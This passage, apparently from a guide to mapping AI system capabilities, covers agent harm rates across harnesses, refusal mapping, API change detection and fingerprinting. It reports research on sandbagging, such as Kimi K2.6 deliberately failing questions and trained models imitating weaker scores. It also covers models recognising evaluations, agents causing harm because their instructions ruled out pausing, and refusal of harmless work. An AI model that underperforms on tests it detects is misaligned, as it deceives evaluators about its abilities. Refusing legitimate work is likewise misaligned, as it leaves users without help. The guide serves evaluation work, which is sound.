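| Qwen3.5-4B in Claude Code | 51.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 92.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 97.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Codex | 97.2% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.3 in Codex | 96.2% | 77.0% |
| GLM-5.3 in Mini-SWE-agent | 96.2% | 28.4% |

The small Qwen model shows why the twins matter. If it had failed harmlessly on every task whose twin it couldn't reliably complete, its harm rate over all 212 tasks would have been about 50%, and it would have looked nearly twice as safe because of its incompetence. However, its very high harm rate is partly a product of the design, because Feng and colleagues used this model to adjust the tasks, aiming for ones where it caused harm but could complete the twin.

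GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max were equally competent in Codex, but their harm rates differed by 39 percentage points. GLM-5.3 was equally competent in two harnesses but caused harm far more often in one. So an agent's ability is a poor predictor of what it will agree to do, and its willingness can depend on the harness.

Feng and colleagues suggest that one reason is that Codex instructs the agent to keep going until it has finished the task. In one Codex run, Kimi K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but went ahead because its instructions ruled out asking for approval. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped.

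An agent that fails a twin may lack the skill, or it may have refused harmless work. Feng and colleagues exclude the task in both cases, so an agent that refuses a lot of harmless work could get a good safety result based on relatively few tasks. Feng and colleagues also ran Claude Code and Codex with permission checks and approvals switched off, so a missing permission is a less likely cause of failure. However, the results don't measure how much harm the agents would cause with those restrictions in place.

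An evaluator mapping capabilities can use the same pairs to estimate whether a system could do a task it refuses. If the system declines a risky task but completes the twin, it probably has the skills that the two tasks share. How much this shows about the risky task depends on which of the required skills the twin doesn't test. Merging code takes the same skill whether or not a check has failed, but a question about yeast doesn't test knowledge of a dangerous organism.

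### Knowledge, refusal and harmful answers

*FUSE* approaches the same problem differently, reporting three results for each model. Knowledge measures how well the model answers multiple-choice questions on chemistry and biology. Defence, scored from 0 to 100, measures how well the model keeps to its limits over five rounds of increasing pressure. Harm measures how usable the model's answers to 200 open-ended technical questions would be to someone with bad intentions. *FUSE* reports it together with how often the model gave no such answer.

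None of these can replace the others. A model may be able to answer many questions that it refuses, and a model that refuses most requests may still give dangerous answers to the rest. A harm score covers only the questions the model answered, so it can't show how often the model answers.

The 12 models in the study include examples of each mismatch. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge but scored 89.9 and 60.2 for defence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.6 for defence and had the highest harm score, 78.0. The harm scores differed little, with the lowest at 69.3. They may also partly reflect good laboratory advice, because 71 of the 200 questions concern chemical safety.

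Across the 12 models, the correlations between the three results ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With so few models, these figures are very uncertain, and the interval for the correlation between knowledge and defence runs from 0.02 to 0.88. The study shows that equally knowledgeable models can behave very differently, but it doesn't establish how strongly knowledge and defence are correlated in general.

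Some of the apparent defence consisted of empty replies. Three Claude Opus models returned them, with no error message, in 68% to 79% of turns. *FUSE* attributes this to a filter that removes replies before they reach the user. An outsider who sees only an empty reply can't tell whether the model refused, a filter intervened or something broke.

*FUSE* counts a conversation with no visible reply as a successful defence. When it excludes these conversations, Claude Opus 4's score falls from 89.9 to 72.8, and its lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrinks from 30 points to 13. Claude Opus 4.5 still scores 98.7 with them excluded, but it would score 28.8 if they all counted as complete failures. These results are good evidence about the filtered service, but they leave wide uncertainty about how the model would perform without the filter.

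The treatment of silence also changes which model looks most harmful. *FUSE* calculates expected harm as

expected harm = share of questions answered × harm score of the answers

Claude Opus 4.5 gave no usable answer to 23% of the questions, but it explicitly refused only 3.5%. The answers it did give had an average harm score of 75.7. If every missing answer counts as zero, its overall score is 58.3 (0.77 × 75.7), the lowest of the 12 models. If only explicit refusals count as zero, its score is 73.0 (0.965 × 75.7), which is higher than GPT-5.5's 66.3. The lower score is more relevant to someone using the filtered service, but the higher one is safer for mapping the model itself, because someone could remove the filter.

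GPT-4o-mini, another language model, did the scoring. Three experts checked 50 conversations and 50 answers. On average, GPT-4o-mini's defence scores were 23.8 points higher than theirs and its harm scores were 18.4 points higher. *FUSE* therefore uses the scores to rank models, not to estimate the absolute level of risk.

### Mapping what a system refuses

An evaluator can't easily list every topic a system might refuse. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automated search for these topics. The search tries six requests about each candidate topic it finds and counts the topic as refused if at least half fail.

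The researchers first tested the search on Tulu-3-8B because its developers had published its safety training data, which gave them a known list of 36 refused topics to compare the results with. They report finding 31 of them, although their breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer queries. This is better than the self-reports described earlier would suggest, but on DeepSeek-R1 the direct question missed the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that the search found.

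Many refusals were unrelated to danger, because Tulu-3's developers had also trained it to decline incomplete requests and questions that treat it as a person. Simple questions about a topic did not reveal these refusals, which depend on how the user asks. The yeast system might likewise decline a dilution problem because the evaluator forgot to state the volume, and she could mistake the refusal for weak arithmetic.

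A refusal can also look like ignorance. DeepSeek-R1 normally claimed to know nothing about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but researchers showed that it could describe them in detail. In a sample with equal numbers of refusals and other replies, the model's written reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals. But 40% of the replies with empty reasoning weren't refusals, so an evaluator who relied on this sign would often be wrong.

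Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove political censorship and released the result as R1-1776. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, the full version explained them, but a version compressed by storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 refused. According to Rager and colleagues, Perplexity's public service ran the compressed version for a time. Perplexity had tested for censorship with a fixed set of questions and found no censorship.

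The evaluator should therefore test the exact version that people will use. In this case, a failure by the compressed model would be poor evidence that the knowledge was gone, because compression doesn't selectively delete facts about one protest.

### Underperforming on purpose

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could do badly on tests of hazardous knowledge, such as WMDP, while keeping their scores on general tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that the models had been instructed to answer wrongly if a right answer might provide dangerous information. The 2024 study established that models can underperform selectively, but it gave little evidence that they would choose to.

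*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes an experiment in which nobody directly told the model to fail. Researchers gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

A system has no obvious reason to hide its ability to convert units, so a map built from harmless probes might seem to avoid this problem. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving Kimi K2.6 ordinary data-analysis questions with and without a note. The note said that the questions were part of a test for dangerous capabilities, and that the model had already answered 10 correctly and would lose some of its abilities if it got any more right.

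The researchers counted an answer as sandbagged if it was wrong and another language model, after reading the full record, judged that Kimi had got it wrong on purpose. For runs with the note, they counted only questions that Kimi had answered correctly without the note.

| Condition | Answers sandbagged |
|---|---|
| Questions alone | 0% |
| Questions with the note | 43% |
| Questions with the note, after further training | 96% |

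The further training used invented documents that supported the note's claims. Before this training, Kimi often suspected the note was false. It sandbagged about 6% of the time when it doubted the note and about 95% of the time when it believed it. The questions were equally harmless throughout, so the difference came from the model's beliefs about their purpose.

This result is weaker support for harmless probes than the 0% suggests. The system prompt gave Kimi the goal of helping as many users as possible, and included instructions to underperform secretly on tests for dangerous capabilities and use its full ability on everything else. Kimi was therefore following instructions both when it failed the questions with the note and when it answered them properly without it. The note itself also contained an instruction to score low. A system that wanted to hide its general ability might sandbag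 the plain questions too.

The experiment shows that harmless content doesn't prevent sandbagging once a system believes that good answers will count against it. The further training suggests how a system could come to believe this without a note. If many public documents said that evaluators use data-analysis questions to look for dangerous abilities, a model trained on those documents might learn to suspect such questions. Haroen and colleagues didn't test this, since even after training the model sandbagged only when the note was present.

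They also looked for similar concealment in models that had not been told to conceal anything. They gave 13 open-weight models simple tests in which misbehaving could help the model avoid a threat such as shutdown. Suspicion of being watched did not reliably make any of the models behave well. These tests concerned misbehaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about sandbagging, and they didn't include the leading closed models.

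### Scoring worse than chance

Psychologists have a test for people who fake an impairment, and evaluators can try it on AI systems. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3

A score of 14 is about 2.5 standard deviations below the 25 expected from guessing, and guessing would produce a score that low only about 0.5% of the time. More likely, the test taker recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

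But the test misses most sandbagging. A system that can answer every question correctly can hide this by guessing at random, which would give it about 25, or it can look mediocre by scoring 50. The test also misses most people who are faking, because they rarely score below chance.

A system can also score low without holding back. If option B is correct on 14 of the 100 questions, a system that always answers B will score 14 without knowing anything. Shuffling the options so that each letter is correct equally often would prevent this. A system that shares common misconceptions will also score below chance on questions based on them.

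Cacioli (April 2026) tried the test on three small models in *Below-Chance Blindness*. He told them to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker models, on 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction to do badly. Llama-3-8B followed it, but by favouring the middle options E and F. On physics questions where E was the right answer, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

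Cacioli also told the models to pick the option least likely to be right. Qwen then scored 2.4% in economics and Phi scored 3.0%, far below chance. These two models could recognise many right answers and avoid them, but they didn't do so when told to underperform. Llama stayed above chance even with the more specific instruction.

The questions listed their options in a fixed order, so Llama's preference for E and F might have come from the wording of the options in those positions. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by changing the order. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after the change. Its accuracy after the change was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when answering honestly.

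This is good evidence that Llama chose largely by position. The pattern was less consistent on individual questions, where Llama gave the same letter before and after the move only 37.3% of the time. Cacioli had decided in advance that confirming Llama stuck to a position on each question would require more than 50%, so by his own standard that result was ambiguous.

An evaluator could look for this pattern by checking whether a system's answers cluster on a few letters. But only one small model has shown it, under one explicit instruction, and nobody knows how often an honest system under pressure would show it too. A more capable system could avoid the right answers without favouring any letter.

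Van der Weij and colleagues proposed another check, based on item difficulty. A weak system that is not holding back fails hard items more often than easy ones, as item response theory assumes. If a system fails half of the easy items and half of the hard ones, low ability is a poor explanation.

A careful sandbagger can avoid this too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them. According to Cacioli, the methods that relied on accuracy failed because the sandbagging models imitated the scores of weaker models. So the yeast evaluator can't assume that a system is honest just because its passes and failures fit a believable ability profile.

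### Can systems tell that they are being tested?

A system that sandbags only on tests has to recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They showed each model 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked it up to five questions about where each record came from. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

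This result is relevant to small probes because most of the tests were chats, largely short questions and answers. The records of real use included a larger share of coding sessions, which might have made them easier to tell apart from the tests. But classifying records only by whether they were chats or coding sessions would have given an AUROC of about 0.60, so the models must have used other clues as well.

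An earlier study by Needham and colleagues, which *EvalDetectBench* builds on, found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tests in which the model acts as an agent. This suggests that models recognise short exchanges less reliably than agent tests, though still much better than chance.

These figures may overstate how often a system notices a test on its own. Li and colleagues asked the models directly and showed them the replies as well as the requests. All the models rated conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini models, mainly because of the style of the replies. A system that receives a probe sees only the request, and nobody asks it whether the request is a test.

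Researchers can also count how often models mention being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Li and colleagues cite a rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such remarks were extremely rare in its tests. The paper treats its count as a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

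A system that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed how strongly models represented being tested. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent that thinks its performance is being tested may take more risks to finish the task, while one that suspects a safety test may refuse harmless work. Either reaction would distort the yeast evaluator's map, even if the agent wasn't sandbagging.

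To sandbag her unit conversions, a system would have to recognise them as a test, believe that a good score would count against it, and act on that belief. In Haroen and colleagues' experiment, the note and the system prompt supplied all of this. Without such help, a system would often have to guess which requests were tests. Suppose it correctly flags 80% of tests but also flags 20% of ordinary requests, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 allows. If one request in 100 is a test, only about 4% of the requests it flags will be tests. A system that did badly on everything it flagged would also do badly on a fifth of its ordinary requests, and its users would probably notice.

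This is the best reason to think that harmless probes are harder to sandbag than openly dangerous ones. It applies only if the probes resemble ordinary requests and the system underperforms only when it sees signs of a test. The evaluator should therefore word each probe as a laboratory worker might and send it in a separate conversation, because the system could easily recognise forty unit conversions in a row as a test.

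## How long does a map stay valid when the system or its set-up changes?

The yeast evaluator maps her system in the first week of a three-month project. In week nine she still reaches it under the same name, but the provider may have changed the system behind it. Her map would then describe a system she no longer uses, and she might get no error message or announcement.

### What can change behind a name

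A provider can retrain the weights or store them at lower numerical precision to save money. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. It can add or remove tools, reduce how much the model reasons before answering, or route requests to another model. Even new chips or a new version of the software that runs the model can change the answers slightly.

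Some of these changes are accidents. The version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions in 2025, and its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

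Other changes are deliberate. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. It recorded this in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have kept using the old name.

An evaluator who suspects that a system has changed needs only a handful of queries to check whether it has, but may need thousands to find out which abilities are different.

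### Detecting that something changed

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some providers return the most likely tokens with the logarithms of their probabilities. Retraining or compressing a model usually alters most of its weights, which shifts these numbers slightly even for a prompt unrelated to the change. The 2025 method, logprob tracking, therefore sends only the letter "x" and requests one token in reply.

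The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because a server processes many requests together and the other requests affect the arithmetic. Logprob tracking separates a change from this noise as follows:

1. Collect ten replies and compare them with ten earlier ones.
2. For each token, average its log probability over the ten earlier replies and over the ten new ones.
3. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring the sign, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result *S*.
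4. Mix the 20 replies, split them at random into two groups of ten and recalculate *S*. Repeat this many times.
5. Work out how often a random split gives an *S* at least as large as the real one. If this is very rare, something has probably changed.

Suppose only two tokens appear. The average for one goes from −1.20 to −1.35 and the average for the other from −2.00 to −1.95. The differences are 0.15 and 0.05, so *S* is 0.10. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.10, noise is an unlikely explanation.

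Chauvin and colleagues tested logprob tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one adjustment of the weights based on one example conversation. Its average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a test that repeatedly asked 100 algebra questions. The margins of error overlap, so the advantage in accuracy is uncertain, but at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with logprob tracking and $332 with the algebra questions. All the methods performed poorly on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

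The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Checking every hour means 8,760 tests a year, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms per endpoint. They therefore flagged a change only when *S* was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

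At that rate, an endpoint would have about a 19% chance of changing at least once during the yeast project. The rate varied between providers, from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks, where the chance would be about 42%. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

In one of the 37 changes, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between tokens and text. Such a change would set off the detector without affecting the model's ability to plan a schedule, and the method can't distinguish it from retraining.

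Many evaluators can't use this method because it needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned them.

### Detecting a change from the text alone

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed B3IT, a method that detects small changes to a model from its ordinary output. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied for the highest score. At temperature 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model writes the token with the highest score. With a border input, small fluctuations decide which score is higher, so the model writes one token on some attempts and the other on the rest. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model writes the same token every time.

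The program finds border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers differ between repeats. It then sends each of these prompts 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. In a later check, it sends five of them three times each, 15 queries in total, and compares the answers with the earlier mix.

Using five prompts reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a change in the model. If the model normally gives each prompt's two answers equally often, it will still give the same answer three times in a row to any one prompt 25% of the time, even when nothing has changed. It will do so on all five only about once in 1,000 checks. If a change has broken the tie on every prompt, the model will give the same answer all three times to each of the five in every check.

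In tests on altered versions of nine small models, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.90 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, the next best method that uses only text had an AUROC of 0.61. With an AUROC of 0.87, any one check can miss a change or raise a false alarm, but an evaluator who checks daily can wait to see whether the difference persists.

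The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The search and checks cost more for models that have to reason before answering, because each query includes some reasoning. The method failed on two endpoints that hide their reasoning, since it needs to see the first token the model writes. This could become a serious restriction as more leading systems hide their reasoning.

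Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found persistent changes on 8 of them, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the later study selected cheap endpoints and defined a change differently. One of the eight changes was Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model, so at least one detection was certainly correct.

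Neither method can rule out every change that matters to a map. Both check only the first token, and a provider could shorten long answers without affecting it. They also test the model at its endpoint, so they miss changes in the evaluator's own software. If that software drops the calendar tool, the model will answer "x" exactly as before but fail to schedule the incubator.

### Identifying the model from short answers

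Once a detector raises an alarm, the evaluator can check whether the model is still the same one, but asking for its name is unreliable. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) list an OpenChat model that claimed to be ChatGPT and a Qwen model that claimed to come from DeepMind. Their program sent up to eight specially written questions and used a trained classifier to identify 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

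Newer methods use everyday questions. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected such answers from 165 models, using ten tasks in four languages. Each model's pattern of answers is a fingerprint that an evaluator can compare with one from a source she trusts.

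Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the test is set to reject the same share of genuine models as it accepts of impostors. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, which take about 120 queries. These rates are low enough to screen endpoints but too high to justify accusing a provider. If 4 endpoints in 100 served the wrong model, a test with a 7.3% error rate would flag about 11 endpoints, 7 of them genuine.

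The test was also less accurate when the trusted fingerprint came from a different provider of the same model, with an AUROC of 0.88 instead of 0.97. Bruckner excluded models with hidden reasoning that cannot be turned off. He did not test whether rewording the questions affects the fingerprint, leaving that to later work.

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) needed fewer answers to pick one model out of 94. He asked each model questions such as "Name a smell" eight times each and counted its answers. To identify an unknown model, his program finds the model whose recorded counts make the unknown model's answers most likely. Suppose one model gave "petrichor" six times out of eight and another never gave it. The program adds 0.1 to each count so that an unseen answer isn't treated as impossible, and one reply of "petrichor" then favours the first model by 6.1 to 0.1, or 61 to 1. The program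 multiplies these ratios over all the answers.

| Questions | Correct with one answer each | Correct with two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |

In a test with 14 of the models, even the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." reduced accuracy by 6 to 9 points, and one that gave the model a name and personality reduced it by 9 to 16. The program also has to choose one of the 94 models, so it will assign any other model to the closest profile.

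Parikh then tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models. His program matched 92 of them to the advertised model. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers that matched Gemma 4, a Google model. Two of its three replies identified the model as Gemma, and the provider charged for exactly as many tokens as Gemma's tokenizer would produce. The provider maintained that it was serving Llama 4 Maverick but did not address the token counts. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter sent four of ten ordinary requests for Llama 4 Maverick to this endpoint. An evaluator using the default routing could therefore have mixed two models' results in one map.

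Another mismatch probably came from a change of settings. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2. When Parikh switched off reasoning at other K2.5 endpoints, the three that gave usable answers also looked like K2. Parikh's method can't distinguish whether the first endpoint served K2.5 without reasoning or K2 under the newer name.

*DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with temperature. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers by slightly more than the average difference between two models of the same family. To address this, the researchers recorded each of their 115 models at eight combinations of sampling settings. They then used 80 short answers to identify a model with unknown settings. Matching it to the nearest recorded fingerprint was 81% accurate, and a trained classifier was 90% accurate.

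DISTDNA was much worse at recognising that a model wasn't in its collection. With a threshold meant to accept 95% of known models, simple matching also accepted 84% of unknown ones, and adding a filter only reduced this to 52%. An evaluator whose provider has switched to a brand-new model could easily get a confident match with an old one.

Even a correct match is weak evidence that the abilities are the same. In Parikh's audit, 18 endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve, although their answers differed detectably from those of other providers. An endpoint could also match its model but refuse requests that the model answers, as the compressed version of R1-1776 did.

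### Finding out which abilities changed

Suppose the system passed 80 of 100 planning probes in week one, and after an alarm it passes 74 of 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.74 × 0.26/100) = 0.059

The fall of 6 points is about one standard error. Chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 16% of the time.

To plan a better test, she has to decide how often she can tolerate a false alarm and how often she wants to detect a real fall. The usual choices are 5% and 80%, which give

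*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.06² ≈ 770

She therefore needs about 770 independent probes for each version. With only 100, she would detect a real fall of 6 points about 17% of the time.

Her map probably covers several abilities. If it covers 18, as ADeLe's profiles do, and she tests each one at the 5% level, she has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. To keep the overall chance at 5%, she needs a stricter threshold for each ability, which raises the requirement to about 1,440 probes per ability and nearly 26,000 for each version of the system. B3IT can signal a change with 15 queries because it only tests whether anything changed, while the evaluator needs to know whether the system got better or worse at each of 18 abilities.

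Repeating the same probes helps a great deal, because only the items whose results change affect the comparison. An easy conversion that the system passes both times adds nothing to the difference between the versions. Suppose she repeats the original 100 probes, and 8 change from pass to fail while 2 change from fail to pass. The score still falls from 80% to 74%. But if the new version were no worse, each of the ten changed items would be at least as likely to improve as to get worse, and the chance of eight or more getting worse would be at most 5.5%.

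This is the exact McNemar test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies to models that have been optimized to run more efficiently. If the result changes on 10% of items, as in this example, she would need about 215 items instead of 770 for each version. The paper reports that the test can identify a fall of 0.3 percentage points as statistically significant. To detect a fall that small from 80% with different items for each version, she would need about 280,000 items per version.

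The saving depends on the answers being fairly stable. If the system had an 80% chance of passing each item on every attempt, 32% of the results would differ when she repeated the items, even if the system hadn't changed, and repeating them would save nothing. Repetition helps because real items vary in difficulty, so the system nearly always passes some and nearly always fails others. She can check this by running the whole set twice in week one, before anything has changed.

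The result from a fixed set applies only to the items in it, so it may miss a change elsewhere. The provider's later training data might also include those items, and a better score would then show only that the system had seen the answers. She should keep some items in reserve and replace part of the set from time to time.

Adaptive testing is very efficient for measuring an ability once, but it is less suited to detecting change because it may choose different items each time. If each of two ability estimates has a standard error of 0.30, their difference has a standard error of 0.42. An evaluator could then reliably detect only a change of at least about 1.2 units, which is larger than the standard deviation of ability among the calibration models. Repeating the items from the first adaptive test would usually give a more precise comparison.

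### The same model in a different set-up

Results can differ just as much when the provider hasn't changed the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day in September 2026.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes both harnesses in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The run with the higher score cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

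The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares the effect of the harness with that of the reasoning budget. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. High reasoning added only about 3 points to the 96.7%. A model that already scores that high has almost no room to improve, so this doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant in general.

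Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported a similar effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the scores it got with GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI had an interest in reporting higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make a large harness effect credible.

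Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The gap is 92 points, of which 55 are the difference between the two models in the same harness and 37 come from switching Astra to a different one. An evaluator who replaced her model and harness at the same time would also combine the two effects. If the old model is still available, she can avoid this by running both models in both harnesses.

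About 20 pass-or-fail probes per set-up would usually reveal a difference as large as Astra's, but only if the probes test something the change affects. A harness that preserves earlier reasoning should hardly affect a unit conversion, which takes one exchange, but it could determine whether the system remembers a spoiled batch during the three-month yeast project. Changing the harness could therefore invalidate the map's predictions about long tasks without changing the result of any short probe.

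Reasoning settings can differ between providers of the same model. Parikh found that DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every call at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on none at 3, and on 38% at the remaining one. An evaluator who mapped the model at one endpoint and used it at another could lose the reasoning without changing her own program.

Wording matters too, as the tests in *Position* showed. If the yeast evaluator rewords her probes between two tests, she could create or hide a 6-point fall.

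Some system prompts change without the user seeing them. OpenRouter recorded 12 input tokens for a one-line question to GPT-4o and 1,247 for the same question to Grok 4.7, so someone adds more than a thousand tokens before the question reaches Grok. Parikh couldn't see the added text or tell whether it came from xAI or OpenRouter. The evaluator can record the token count for a fixed message and check whether it changes, which costs almost nothing. This won't catch everything, since five models gave the current date even though the billed tokens included no text containing it.

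### How hard the evaluator tried

A map also depends on how thorough the elicitation was. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would.

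Gains of that size can make a map outdated even if the weights, the harness and the provider's settings stay the same. If another user publishes a better prompt in week nine, the system may pass a scheduling probe it failed in week one.

The institute has a checklist to make elicitation experiments comparable. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They look for glaring failures, such as a model that isn't using its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that could help. They develop and test prompts on separate data, because a prompt adjusted to particular questions would make the model look more capable than it is. They report failures as well as successes in a shared format, so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments.

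Such a checklist makes it easier to tell whether a new result comes from a better model or a more determined evaluator, but it can't show that the evaluator found the best prompt. The institute also points out that malicious users differ in their skill, knowledge and computing resources, so the right amount of effort depends on whose use the map is meant to predict. The yeast evaluator can use the prompts and tools her laboratory will use, but someone who wants to show that a system lacks a dangerous ability has to try much harder to elicit it.

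### A routine for re-testing

Re-measuring every ability each week would cost too much, and waiting for a failure could ruin the project. A cheaper routine uses the change detectors to decide when to run the expensive tests:

1. **Record the configuration.** Write down the provider, the exact model version, the numerical precision if the provider states it, the system prompt, the tools, the reasoning budget, the sampling settings and the version of the harness. Add the date and the number of tokens charged for a fixed message. If the provider offers a dated version of the model, use it instead of a name that always points to the latest one, and turn off automatic routing between providers.
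2. **Collect reference answers on the same day as the map.** These include the answers to the border inputs, or the log probabilities if the provider returns them, and a fingerprint from about 40 one-word questions. Run a fixed set of scored probes twice to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
3. **Repeat the cheap checks every day.** Fifteen border-input queries and one token count are enough. Treat a single unusual result as a reason to check again, because daily tests with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce three or four false alarms a year.
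4. **If the difference persists, look for its cause.** Compare the current configuration with the recorded one, read the provider's changelog and repeat the fingerprint. A different identity makes the whole map doubtful. The same identity with a new reasoning setting suggests starting with the probes that require reasoning.
5. **Repeat the fixed probes and compare them item by item.** Re-measure the abilities that seem to have moved, using more items. Mark the other entries as observations of the earlier version until someone tests them again.
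6. **Run the fixed probes on a schedule even without an alarm.** Do the same after any change to the harness, the tools or the prompts, since the detectors test only the model. Include at least one long task.

The fixed set should contain probes at several levels of difficulty. If the system already passes every probe, the set can show whether it has gotten worse but not whether it has improved, and an evaluator watching for dangerous abilities cares most about improvement. For the yeast project, the set might include conversions the system always gets right, schedules it rebuilds about half the time, and a contaminated culture it has never diagnosed correctly.

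BenchPress was more accurate when its table included recent models, so a predicted score in the map can become less reliable as the models used to predict it get older, even if the evaluator's own system stays the same. She should record which models each prediction came from and recalculate it when results for newer models appear.

If the system changes in week nine, she could pause the project while she repeats the probes, or return to the earlier version if the provider still offers it. Before the new version works on the cultures, she can give it the saved records from week eight, ask it to plan the next four days, and compare its plan with what the old version did. This check takes a few minutes and tests the ability she needs next.

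## How do these maps compare with structured evaluation batteries?

By week nine, the yeast evaluator has worked with her system every day and has a sense of what it does well. She also has her map, with its estimates and margins of error. The developer has published results from its own battery, which took specialists weeks and included tests she could never run. Her impressions, the map and the battery can disagree, and they support different decisions.

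| | A user's impression | A map from chosen probes | A structured battery |
|---|---|---|---|
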